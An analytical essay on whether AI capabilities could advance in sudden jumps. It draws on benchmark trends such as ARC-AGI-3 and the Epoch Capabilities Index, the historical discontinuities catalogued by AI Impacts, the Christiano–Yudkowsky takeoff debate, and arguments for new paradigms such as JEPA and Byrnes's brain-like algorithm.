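### ARC-AGI-3 and the index in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments whose rules the player must work out. People can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. On the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in September. Over those six months, the ECI stayed close to its trend.

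The ECI's formula shows how both can be true. GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 167, 12 points above Claude Opus 4.6 at 155. On a benchmark with a gentle slope, where the log-odds of success rise by 0.1 for each ECI point, those 12 points raise a score of 0.5 percent to only 1.6 percent. With a slope of 0.48, they raise it to 62.7 percent. Ho and colleagues relate the slope to how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard for a model, the model will fail nearly all of them until it is good enough, then start to pass many at around the same time.

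Claude Opus 5's intermediate score of 30 percent is a partial check on the formula. With a slope of 0.48, the formula predicts about 11 percent at the model's ECI of 161.6. It would predict 30 percent at an ECI of 164.2, which is just inside the model's uncertainty range. A steep slope could therefore explain the whole rise, but some of it could also come from progress on this type of puzzle in particular, which the formula would not capture.

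On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Because the harness affects the score so much, the jump from 0.5 to 62.7 percent is the fairer comparison. The gap between the two harnesses' scores also suggests that keeping track of past observations was a major obstacle for the model, at least on these puzzles.

A combined index can still hide a real jump. If a model improves enormously on one benchmark and not at all on the others, the fitting program will keep its capability score near the level implied by the other benchmarks and treat the unusual result as an error. Ho and colleagues found smaller cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its capability score predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken. They cite an analysis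 that found a second dimension in the scores, combining strong coding with poor vision and mathematics, which its author named "Claudiness".

The ECI would register a jump in general ability, since that would raise many scores together, but it dilutes a jump in one skill. A single-skill jump would be easier to find in the fit's residual errors, much as splitting the average loss exposes breakthroughs during training. Even a general jump could be hard to measure near the frontier. Older benchmarks contribute little once models score close to 100 percent, and the difficulty of the newest ones is uncertain because few models do well on them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the institute had added another seven benchmarks to the index to keep up.

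The best candidate for a jump that the ECI diluted in 2026 comes from a narrower test of how long a task a model can complete without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The low end of the new estimate is about twice their 2028 figure, and the middle is close to their end-of-decade figure.

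They give a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solves nearly all their tasks, which is also the problem with METR's suite. Even 8 minutes would be ahead of the 2028 forecast. A new architecture could produce a gain like this by letting the network carry out more steps internally, but so could heavier training on reasoning, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which did.

### Claude Mythos Preview

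In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Whether the model was a leap or a normal step depends on the measure.

The case for a leap rests on cybersecurity. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI counted about 1,500 disclosures of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities by 21 notable organizations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the record for any month before Mythos Preview's release. This is evidence of a large effect outside the laboratory, which benchmark scores rarely provide. But the number of disclosures depends on how many people are searching as well as how good their tools are. Software contains a backlog of old flaws, and a modest improvement that made searching cheap enough could have exposed much of it at once. A better test would give Mythos Preview and its predecessor the same code and budget, and compare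 what they find.

METR's measure is compatible with both readings. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours on the revised suite. By early April, the frontier would have reached about 11 hours at a doubling time of 131 days, or about 15 hours at 89 days. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which is well above the slower trend but only slightly above the faster one. Because this is a lower bound from a suite with too few hard tasks, it doesn't rule out a much larger jump.

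The ECI gives the most support to those who see a normal step, though only indirectly, because Epoch AI's September data has no score for Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 when the trend line stood at 162. That was a big step for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, had scored 4.8 points lower, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the current rate. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7 in April, so the step only brought Anthropic roughly level with the frontier.

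A jump in the ability to find vulnerabilities therefore seems plausible, and perhaps likely. The evidence for a jump in general ability is much weaker.

### Where past algorithmic gains came from

Reasoning models are too new to show how a new method's effects develop over a decade. The transformer, introduced in 2017, has a longer record, and it counts as a paradigm shift because it replaced the core architecture of language models.

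Researchers measure such changes with the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach the same loss, the new method has a gain of 10. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated these gains from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a gain of roughly 22,000, although they did not directly observe a gain that large.

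They credited the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Since gains multiply, its share of the total is log 7 divided by log 20,000, or about 20 percent. They also looked for a lasting speed-up by comparing the trend before and after various dates. Only a cutoff at the start of 2017 produced a pronounced difference, and they concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration.

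This estimate assumes that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale. If its advantage actually grew with compute, much of that growth would be counted in the general yearly trend and look like the result of many smaller inventions.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this possibility by training small transformers and LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They put the gap at about 77 times at the compute levels typical of 2017.

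Most other improvements made little difference. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual features of a modern transformer, such as its activation functions and its way of encoding word order, and found that each contributed less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold total at small scale, while the measured total was 7.9-fold.

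They then extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and divided the total gain into three parts:

1. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a factor of 352.
2. Training smaller models on more data, as later scaling laws recommended, gave a factor of 3.7.
3. All the improvements that work equally well at any scale gave a factor of 2.6.

Together these come to about 3,360. The first two, whose benefit depends on scale, account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms, and the transformer alone for 72 percent, far above the 20 percent in the 2024 estimate. This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues, who attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

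The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. Some earlier studies found that architecture hardly affects the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. They did find that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the explained gain when the difference between the exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller. The exact shares are doubtful, but the measured gap did widen with compute, so any single figure for the transformer's contribution is misleading.

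### Why a shift can look gradual

The benefit of a method with a higher scaling exponent grows as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if compute increases by a factor of 4.1 each year, the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year. Over six years that multiplies the advantage by 19, with no new ideas. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same sequence of models has a constant advantage of about a factor of 2, so its algorithmic progress is zero. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the record shows steady invention or one old breakthrough.

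A smooth trend line is therefore poor evidence that no shift took place. The transformer may have been a sudden change in method that affected the trend gradually, as developers bought the compute to exploit it. Reasoning models had a more visible effect, probably because developers could build them immediately from large pretrained networks. If developers had to pretrain a future architecture from scratch, they could not take this shortcut.

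Slower compute growth would also reduce the gains from existing methods. Under the same relationship, if compute only doubled each year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 27 percent a year instead of 63. Forecasts that multiply compute growth by a separate, constant rate of algorithmic progress would therefore understate how much progress would slow.

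## Sudden jumps in the history of other technologies

The transformer and reasoning models are too few examples to show how often a new method produces a sudden jump. Older technologies have longer records. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched those records for sudden jumps to get a baseline for judging whether AI is likely to advance abruptly.

### Measuring a jump in years

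The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from questions they posted online or from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. Others came from readers, whom the project offered $50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) reports results for 38 trends in about 21 areas.

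AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers measured jumps in years of progress. For each new record, they estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or as constant percentage growth. They then calculated how long it would have taken to reach the record at that rate, and subtracted the time that had actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new device that reaches 800 has made a gain of 200, which equals 100 years of progress. Since five years have passed, the device arrived 95 years early. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a leap that only makes up for a century without progress doesn't count as a jump.

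The project recorded jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. This was a personal judgement rather than a statistical test, but it removed many doubtful cases, leaving only 14 of the 39 large jumps. When data are sparse or noisy, a record can easily be a century ahead of the fitted line.

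### Ten events worth more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten events that caused the 14 robust large jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump.

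On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a robust large jump each year, yet these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. At that rate, the chance of a jump in a given trend over a decade is about 1 percent, and someone following 38 independent trends would have a 32 percent chance of seeing at least one in that time. But if AI makes as much progress in a decade as older technologies made in a century, the chance for a single trend might be nearer 10 percent.

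### Nuclear weapons

The strength of an explosive can be expressed as the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best value rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500, or another eleven doublings. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

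Most of the jump in explosive power from chemical to nuclear weapons came from new physics. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials. Hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel on the list, holds 142 megajoules. The weakest nuclear source, the decay of tritium, releases about 580,000 megajoules, and uranium fission releases about 80 million. Because no energy source fell between the chemical and nuclear ones, even a poor nuclear weapon was likely to be far stronger than any chemical one.

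Grace suggests that a threshold also contributed to the jump. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller amount of material for the reaction to continue. Engineers therefore couldn't start with a bomb barely better than TNT and improve it. The commenter Gwern objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing an American device with the force of only 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that even this device seems to have been powerful for its weight, and the jump was in explosive power per unit of weight.

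The threshold can explain only a small part of the jump. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had improved steadily over those years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress every year. The closer parallel in AI is therefore a paradigm shift that draws on something new, rather than an existing method that crosses a threshold.

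Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in cost-effectiveness. Around 1946, an additional nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT. Including the cost of developing the bomb and building the factories raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible explanation for the lack of a jump: people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are many small ones to find.

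### Crossing the Atlantic

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, averaging 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts the jump at 351 years of progress.

Aircraft had become faster gradually. As Grace points out, the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years, planes improved in both speed and range without affecting the Atlantic record. Once they could fly far enough, the record reflected all their gains in speed at once.

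Earlier records for crossing the ocean showed no sign of this jump. Someone who followed the speed and range of aircraft could have expected it, though probably not its exact date. Grace makes this argument explicitly about ballistic missiles. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted that the first one with enough range would break the speed record by a huge margin.

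The flight is a good example of a hidden threshold because there was evidence of earlier progress, but not in the measure that jumped. Similarly, a count of completed tasks can hide an AI agent's progress on individual steps.

### Superconductors and changes in rate

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* tracks the record high for this temperature from 1911, when it was about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year and was still below 30 kelvin in 1985. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much higher.

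In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, which was surprising mainly because of the existing theory of superconductivity. A related ceramic reached 93 kelvin the next year. At the previous rate of progress, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years, so it came 140 years early. Another material reached 105 kelvin in the same year, and researchers passed 130 kelvin by 1993.

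From 1986 onward, the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year. Excluding the jump itself, the rate was about 3.8 kelvin a year, still nine times the old one. The apparent ceiling held for the materials physicists already knew but not for the new family, whose first member beat the old record only slightly.

Several other trends also sped up sharply:

| Record | Development | Earlier rate | Later rate | Size of jump |
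|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature | Ceramic of 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 140 years |
| Aircraft speed | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 19 years |
| Land speed | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | under 10 years |
| Light intensity | Argon flashes, 1943 | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year | about 1,000 years, not robust |

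Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change in rate. In 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump of at least ten years. If the association is real, a jump is a sign that further fast progress may follow. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

Some of the association probably comes from the method. Suppose progress accelerates from 1 unit a year to 10, with no jump, and the next record comes five years later. That 50-unit gain equals 50 years of progress at the old rate, so the method counts it as a jump of 45 years. AI Impacts generally waited for the third point on a faster trend before adopting the new rate, which made such cases more likely. When data are sparse, it can be impossible to tell a change in rate from a jump in level.

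### AlexNet and computer chess

The project completed studies of two AI trends and found no ten-year jump in either. One covered ImageNet, an annual competition to label photographs. In 2010 and 2011, every team mislabelled at least 25 percent of the images. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network whose success helped start the deep-learning boom, mislabelled 16.4 percent.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the previous trend if progress is measured by the error rate, 4 years ahead if measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and 6 years ahead if measured by 1 divided by the error rate. The last two measures give more credit for reducing an error rate that is already low. Nobody can say which measure gives the right trend, because the competition had run for only two years before AlexNet.

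Chess has a longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018, based on games between programs. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. Some of it came from faster computers, which the testers introduced at the same time as a much stronger program.

In a list of proposed research quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts singled out recent Go programs as particularly important to check. But its results contain no study of Go, so they leave out AlphaGo, the program that defeated top human players in 2016.

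Ten years is also a very high threshold for AI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a ten-year jump equals making training ten billion times as efficient. Reasoning models produced a jump of about nine months of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the project would not have recorded. Yet that jump came with a lasting increase in the pace of progress. AI Impacts' results are therefore useful for judging the chance of an enormous leap, but are of little use for smaller jumps that could still offset a slowdown in scaling.

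### How representative the sample is

AI Impacts chose trends because people thought they contained jumps, and it calls the frequency of jumps it found a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The bias may be limited, because AI Impacts covered some trends for only part of their history, and Grace says the researchers found many jumps where they weren't looking for them.

The choice of curve can affect the apparent size of a jump even more than the choice of trends. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' growth rate was itself rising, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. AI forecasters face the same choice, since a model far above a straight trend line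 may fit a curve that bends upward.

Jumps were also much more common in single features than in overall performance. The sixteen trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, contained 73 of the 88 jumps of any size. The six that tracked how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, contained two jumps, neither of them large. If each of these six had had the average trend's 39 percent chance of a large jump, the chance of finding none would have been about 5 percent. The project found no jumps in overall value for money, but it had only three measures of it and the data were poor.

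This pattern fits what happened in AI in 2026, when scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply while the broad capabilities index stayed near its trend. The pattern suggests that jumps on individual tests will be fairly common, and that a jump in overall usefulness would be much more surprising.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on thresholds

Researchers disagree about whether any of this history applies to AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, like agriculture and industry, with each invention making others possible. In 2021, Yudkowsky had a similar argument with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

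Christiano expects very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI. The weaker versions would already be valuable, so people would invest in improving them, and the most powerful system would be one more step in an already active industry. He thinks large jumps happen mainly in areas where few people work. For example, few people worked on aeroplanes before the Wright brothers, and planes had to become much better before they mattered economically. By then an industry had grown up around them. Similarly, little money had gone into Go programs before AlphaGo. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated the size of AlphaGo's jump, and asked whether neural networks would stand out on a graph of chess programs over time.

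Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions will exist but doubts that they will resemble what Christiano has in mind. An hour before the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, started a self-sustaining reaction, it was almost able to do so but was producing far less power than it did afterwards. Similarly, the Wrights' earlier prototypes were not simply much slower versions of their first powered aeroplane. He argues that after any sudden advance in AI, someone will be able to look back and find a precedent.

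A simple model of a reactor shows how both could be right. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 1,000 generations, the number of fissions per generation has changed by a factor of k^1000. At k = 0.99 the reaction has almost died out, while at k = 1.01, about 2 percent higher, it has grown about 21,000-fold. But below the threshold of k = 1, one initial fission leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), fissions. That is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, so an observer who measured this total would see the threshold approaching.

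Yudkowsky used a reactor going critical as an analogy for AI that improves itself faster and faster. Grace warns against treating the historical jump in the power of explosives, which is a different event, as support for that analogy, since that jump came mostly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

Rob Bensinger, who joined the 2021 discussion, questioned using a historical reference class at all. Whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do scientific reasoning at a human level with modest computing power is a fact about computation, and the lengths of bridges and sizes of ships seem to have no bearing on it. This is a good objection to reading the 0.1 percent rate as the probability of a breakthrough in AI. It is less effective against Christiano, who also argues that progress tends to be gradual because when many people are looking for improvements, they tend to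 find and use the weaker versions first.

Christiano asked why, even if AI systems worked entirely without people, their progress would be close to zero and then suddenly become very fast. Yudkowsky compared this to asking, at the time of *Homo erectus*, for a forecast of humanity's effect on the climate. An ability can develop for a long time before it affects the quantity that people later care about, so a smooth trend in that quantity offers little reassurance. But the comparison doesn't show that AI has a sudden jump ahead.

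Whether a field counts as crowded depends on how broadly one defines it. Another participant pointed out that heavier-than-air flight had few researchers in 1903, while flight in general, including balloons and airships, had many more. After a breakthrough, a defender of gradual progress could always define the field so that the winning approach counts as neglected. Christiano replied that small groups with sudden successes account for a very small share of technological progress, however one measures it. AI Impacts' 14 percent figure does not directly test this claim, because some of its jumps, including nuclear weapons, came from huge projects.

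Christiano's argument is strongest for the current paradigm, where companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and sell every intermediate version. It gives less reason to doubt a jump from an approach that few people are pursuing. Even such an approach would cause a jump only if its early versions were nearly useless, or if it became competitive before other developers had time to adopt it.

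## The argument that general AI needs a new paradigm

Some prominent researchers advocate approaches that few people pursue. Yann LeCun (Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025), Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus and François Chollet argue that current training leaves out something essential to general intelligence, but they disagree about what it is.

Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current recipe is insufficient for AGI, and say it will need to evolve in some ways. This is a much weaker claim than saying a paradigm shift will be necessary. Researchers disagree about whether developers can add each missing ability to a large pretrained transformer or must replace the transformer or its training to get it.

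### Learning from little experience

Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. That is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions more in simulation.

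Sutskever made a similar complaint about language models in a November 2025 interview. He said they generalize dramatically worse than people, and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at that and little else. Each training step changes a model's parameters only slightly, so the model usually needs many examples of a task to do it reliably. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they now learn much more from each example. If so, progress will be slow wherever data are scarce, as they are in most original research.

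The driving comparison is unfair in one respect, because a teenager has already spent some 16 years learning how objects and people move before the 50 hours begin. Experiments with simple video games support this objection. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave a program general concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games about as quickly as people do. This is probably the best result for an alternative approach, but the researchers supplied the concepts by hand and did not use deep learning, so it doesn't show that a deep network could acquire the same concepts from the amount of experience a person gets.

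Another proposal keeps neural networks but changes how developers train them. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests training extremely large networks on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets, with very large parameter changes at each step. Gwern hopes the network would skip past solutions that fit the data narrowly and settle on one that generalizes as people do. With ordinary methods, enlarging a network without adding data soon stops helping, so the proposal depends on the new training method working much better.

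### Learning after deployment

A language model can consult notes and earlier messages, but its parameters do not change even after a month of work on someone's project. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks an intelligent system should learn continually from the consequences of its actions.

People often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of scaling. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) separates two readings of the essay. The hard reading is that scale is all you need, and the soft reading is that methods built on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation. Language models fit the hard reading well. On the soft reading, they could be among the methods that lose, because nearly all the knowledge in them comes from text that people wrote. Sutton leans toward this second view.

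Training the model further on its own work is a remedy only if there is some outside check on that work. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70 percent of the time, and its developer trains it on a large sample of its answers. The sample is 70 percent right, which matches what the model already predicts. The expected loss −Σ p(x) ln q(x) is lowest when the new probabilities q equal the old probabilities p, so on average the training changes nothing. If a checker first removes the wrong answers, the same training raises the success rate.

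In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Sutton's group at the University of Alberta reported a more basic problem with continual training. Standard networks gradually lost the ability to learn when trained on a long series of new tasks. In an image-recognition experiment, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 percent early in the series to 77 percent by the 2,000th task, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. The group largely prevented the decline with a modest change to the learning procedure, continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values, but the networks were tiny compared with a language model.

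Developers may not need a single network that learns forever. A million copies of a model could each work for a week, and the developer could train the next model on the best of what they produced. Human knowledge also grows as each generation teaches the next. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which a new model learns from the papers, proofs and software that earlier ones produced, and note that some people already call this continual learning. They compare it to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play while its design stayed fixed. But AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to determine who had won every game, and a model working in a hospital or a law firm would rarely get such clear feedback.

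### Models of cause and effect

LeCun's main objection to language models is that they "can't truly reason or plan, because they lack a model of the world" (IO+, *Europe's $1B AI bet*, 2026). A world model, in this sense, predicts how a situation will change and how an action would affect it, so that a system can compare plans before acting. LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022 as a way to learn such a model.

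The design responds to a difference between text and video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network trained to output a single frame with the lowest average squared error will average the possibilities. If a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, the best frame shows a faint ball in both places. The network also has to predict every leaf and shadow, although most of these details are unpredictable and don't need to be predicted.

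JEPA avoids predicting pixels. In a typical version, training works like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers called a representation.
2. Another encoder does the same for a hidden part, such as the next few seconds.
3. A predictor tries to calculate the hidden part's representation from the visible part's. It may also receive an action, such as the movement of a robot's arm.
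4. The loss is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one, and training adjusts the networks to reduce it.

IO+ gives the example of a car that has to avoid a bouncing ball. The car needs the ball's path but not its texture. If the representation records only position and speed, two balls with different patterns but the same motion have the same representation, and the loss doesn't penalize the predictor for ignoring the pattern.

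Because the encoders are free to discard details, they could end up giving the same numbers for every video. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers prevent this collapse, for example, by penalizing representations that vary too little or by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. Next-token prediction doesn't need such safeguards because the correct token comes from the text rather than from the network.

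The best-known result is Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. For each task, the robot receives a picture of the goal. The model predicts the results of many possible movements, and the robot makes the one whose predicted representation is closest to that of the picture. Meta reported that the robot could pick up and place objects it had never seen before, with success rates of 65 to 80 percent. LeCun makes the larger claim that the same approach will support long plans made of steps and sub-steps, including plans for office work. According to Transformer, planning with such models is still limited to fairly short and specific tasks.

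Some recent theory favours JEPA. Backlist's *Why latent prediction can need exponentially less data than token prediction* (2026) summarizes a paper on data with several hidden levels of structure, as when letters form words and words form sentences. According to the paper, the data needed to predict tokens grows exponentially with the number of levels, while predicting a network's own representations avoids this growth. This could matter a lot when text is running short, but the result concerns an idealized kind of data. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from late May as proof of the JEPA training target. Researchers close to LeCun wrote them, and a proof about a training target doesn't show that the resulting systems will be more capable.

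Systems can also learn world models without JEPA. Google DeepMind has been building models that generate simulated worlds directly. Language models form complex internal representations to predict text, although critics doubt that these are reliable enough for planning. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among possible paradigm shifts, but they also discuss the possibility that developers might integrate world models into current systems, or that world models might emerge in them, as the current paradigm evolves. So even if LeCun is right about the missing ability, it may not require a new architecture.

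### Invention beyond the training data

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize well only to cases resembling their training examples. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a network with explicit rules and logic. Chollet makes a related argument about measuring intelligence. In 2019, he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score on a familiar task may reflect only practice. He created the ARC puzzles to test this efficiency, and his company Ndea is trying to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for a short program that explains a set of examples.

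In July 2024, two neurosymbolic systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, combined neural networks with formal proof to score 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points on the new problems with proofs written in ordinary language. Explicit logic had helped the earlier systems, but it was not necessary for large language models to solve this kind of problem.

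Results in research mathematics have moved even further. In mid-2025, a commenter in an online discussion of these questions who used OpenAI's o3 for mathematical work said more than 95 percent of its attempts at nontrivial proofs contained errors. By autumn 2026, Genewein and colleagues could cite hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They also cite a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

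These results make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what people have written. A narrower objection is that mathematics has unusually clear problems and unusually good checks. People invented whole branches of mathematics, including the concepts and the questions, without a computer to check their work. A stronger test would be whether a model can produce a new and useful theory in a field where checking it takes years of experiments or argument.

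Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the foundation Chollet co-founded, have risen steeply. This suggests that developing the current paradigm further can also improve how models handle unfamiliar rules, at least in small artificial worlds.

### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies AGI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the most abrupt paradigm shift. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that whoever discovers it could reach superintelligence within two years, or even in a single training run.

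Byrnes regards the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times, starting from random connections. The instructions for it have to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one algorithm to learn to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which it evolved for. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned any of them into a program that does what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

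Language models, in contrast, get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This makes them useful early, but Byrnes expects it to limit how far they can go beyond existing knowledge. He says that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not. (A commenter cites a 2017 experiment in which groups of simple neural agents, trained together from scratch, did develop a basic compositional language.) A brain-like system would start from nothing, so it would look worse than a chatbot for most of its development. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go far past it.

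He gives three rough estimates:

- Training a human-level system would take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. For GPT-4, that means about 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, would finish in 23 days at full speed.
- Getting from a system that is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.
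- The new paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though Byrnes stresses that nobody knows.

If the compute estimate is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known.

Byrnes addresses the objection that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found the algorithm. He concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But he gives examples of simple ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, is still unsolved after carrying a $1 million prize for decades, but that doesn't prove the solution must be long and complicated. His main answer is again that the cortex shows researchers have not found everything.

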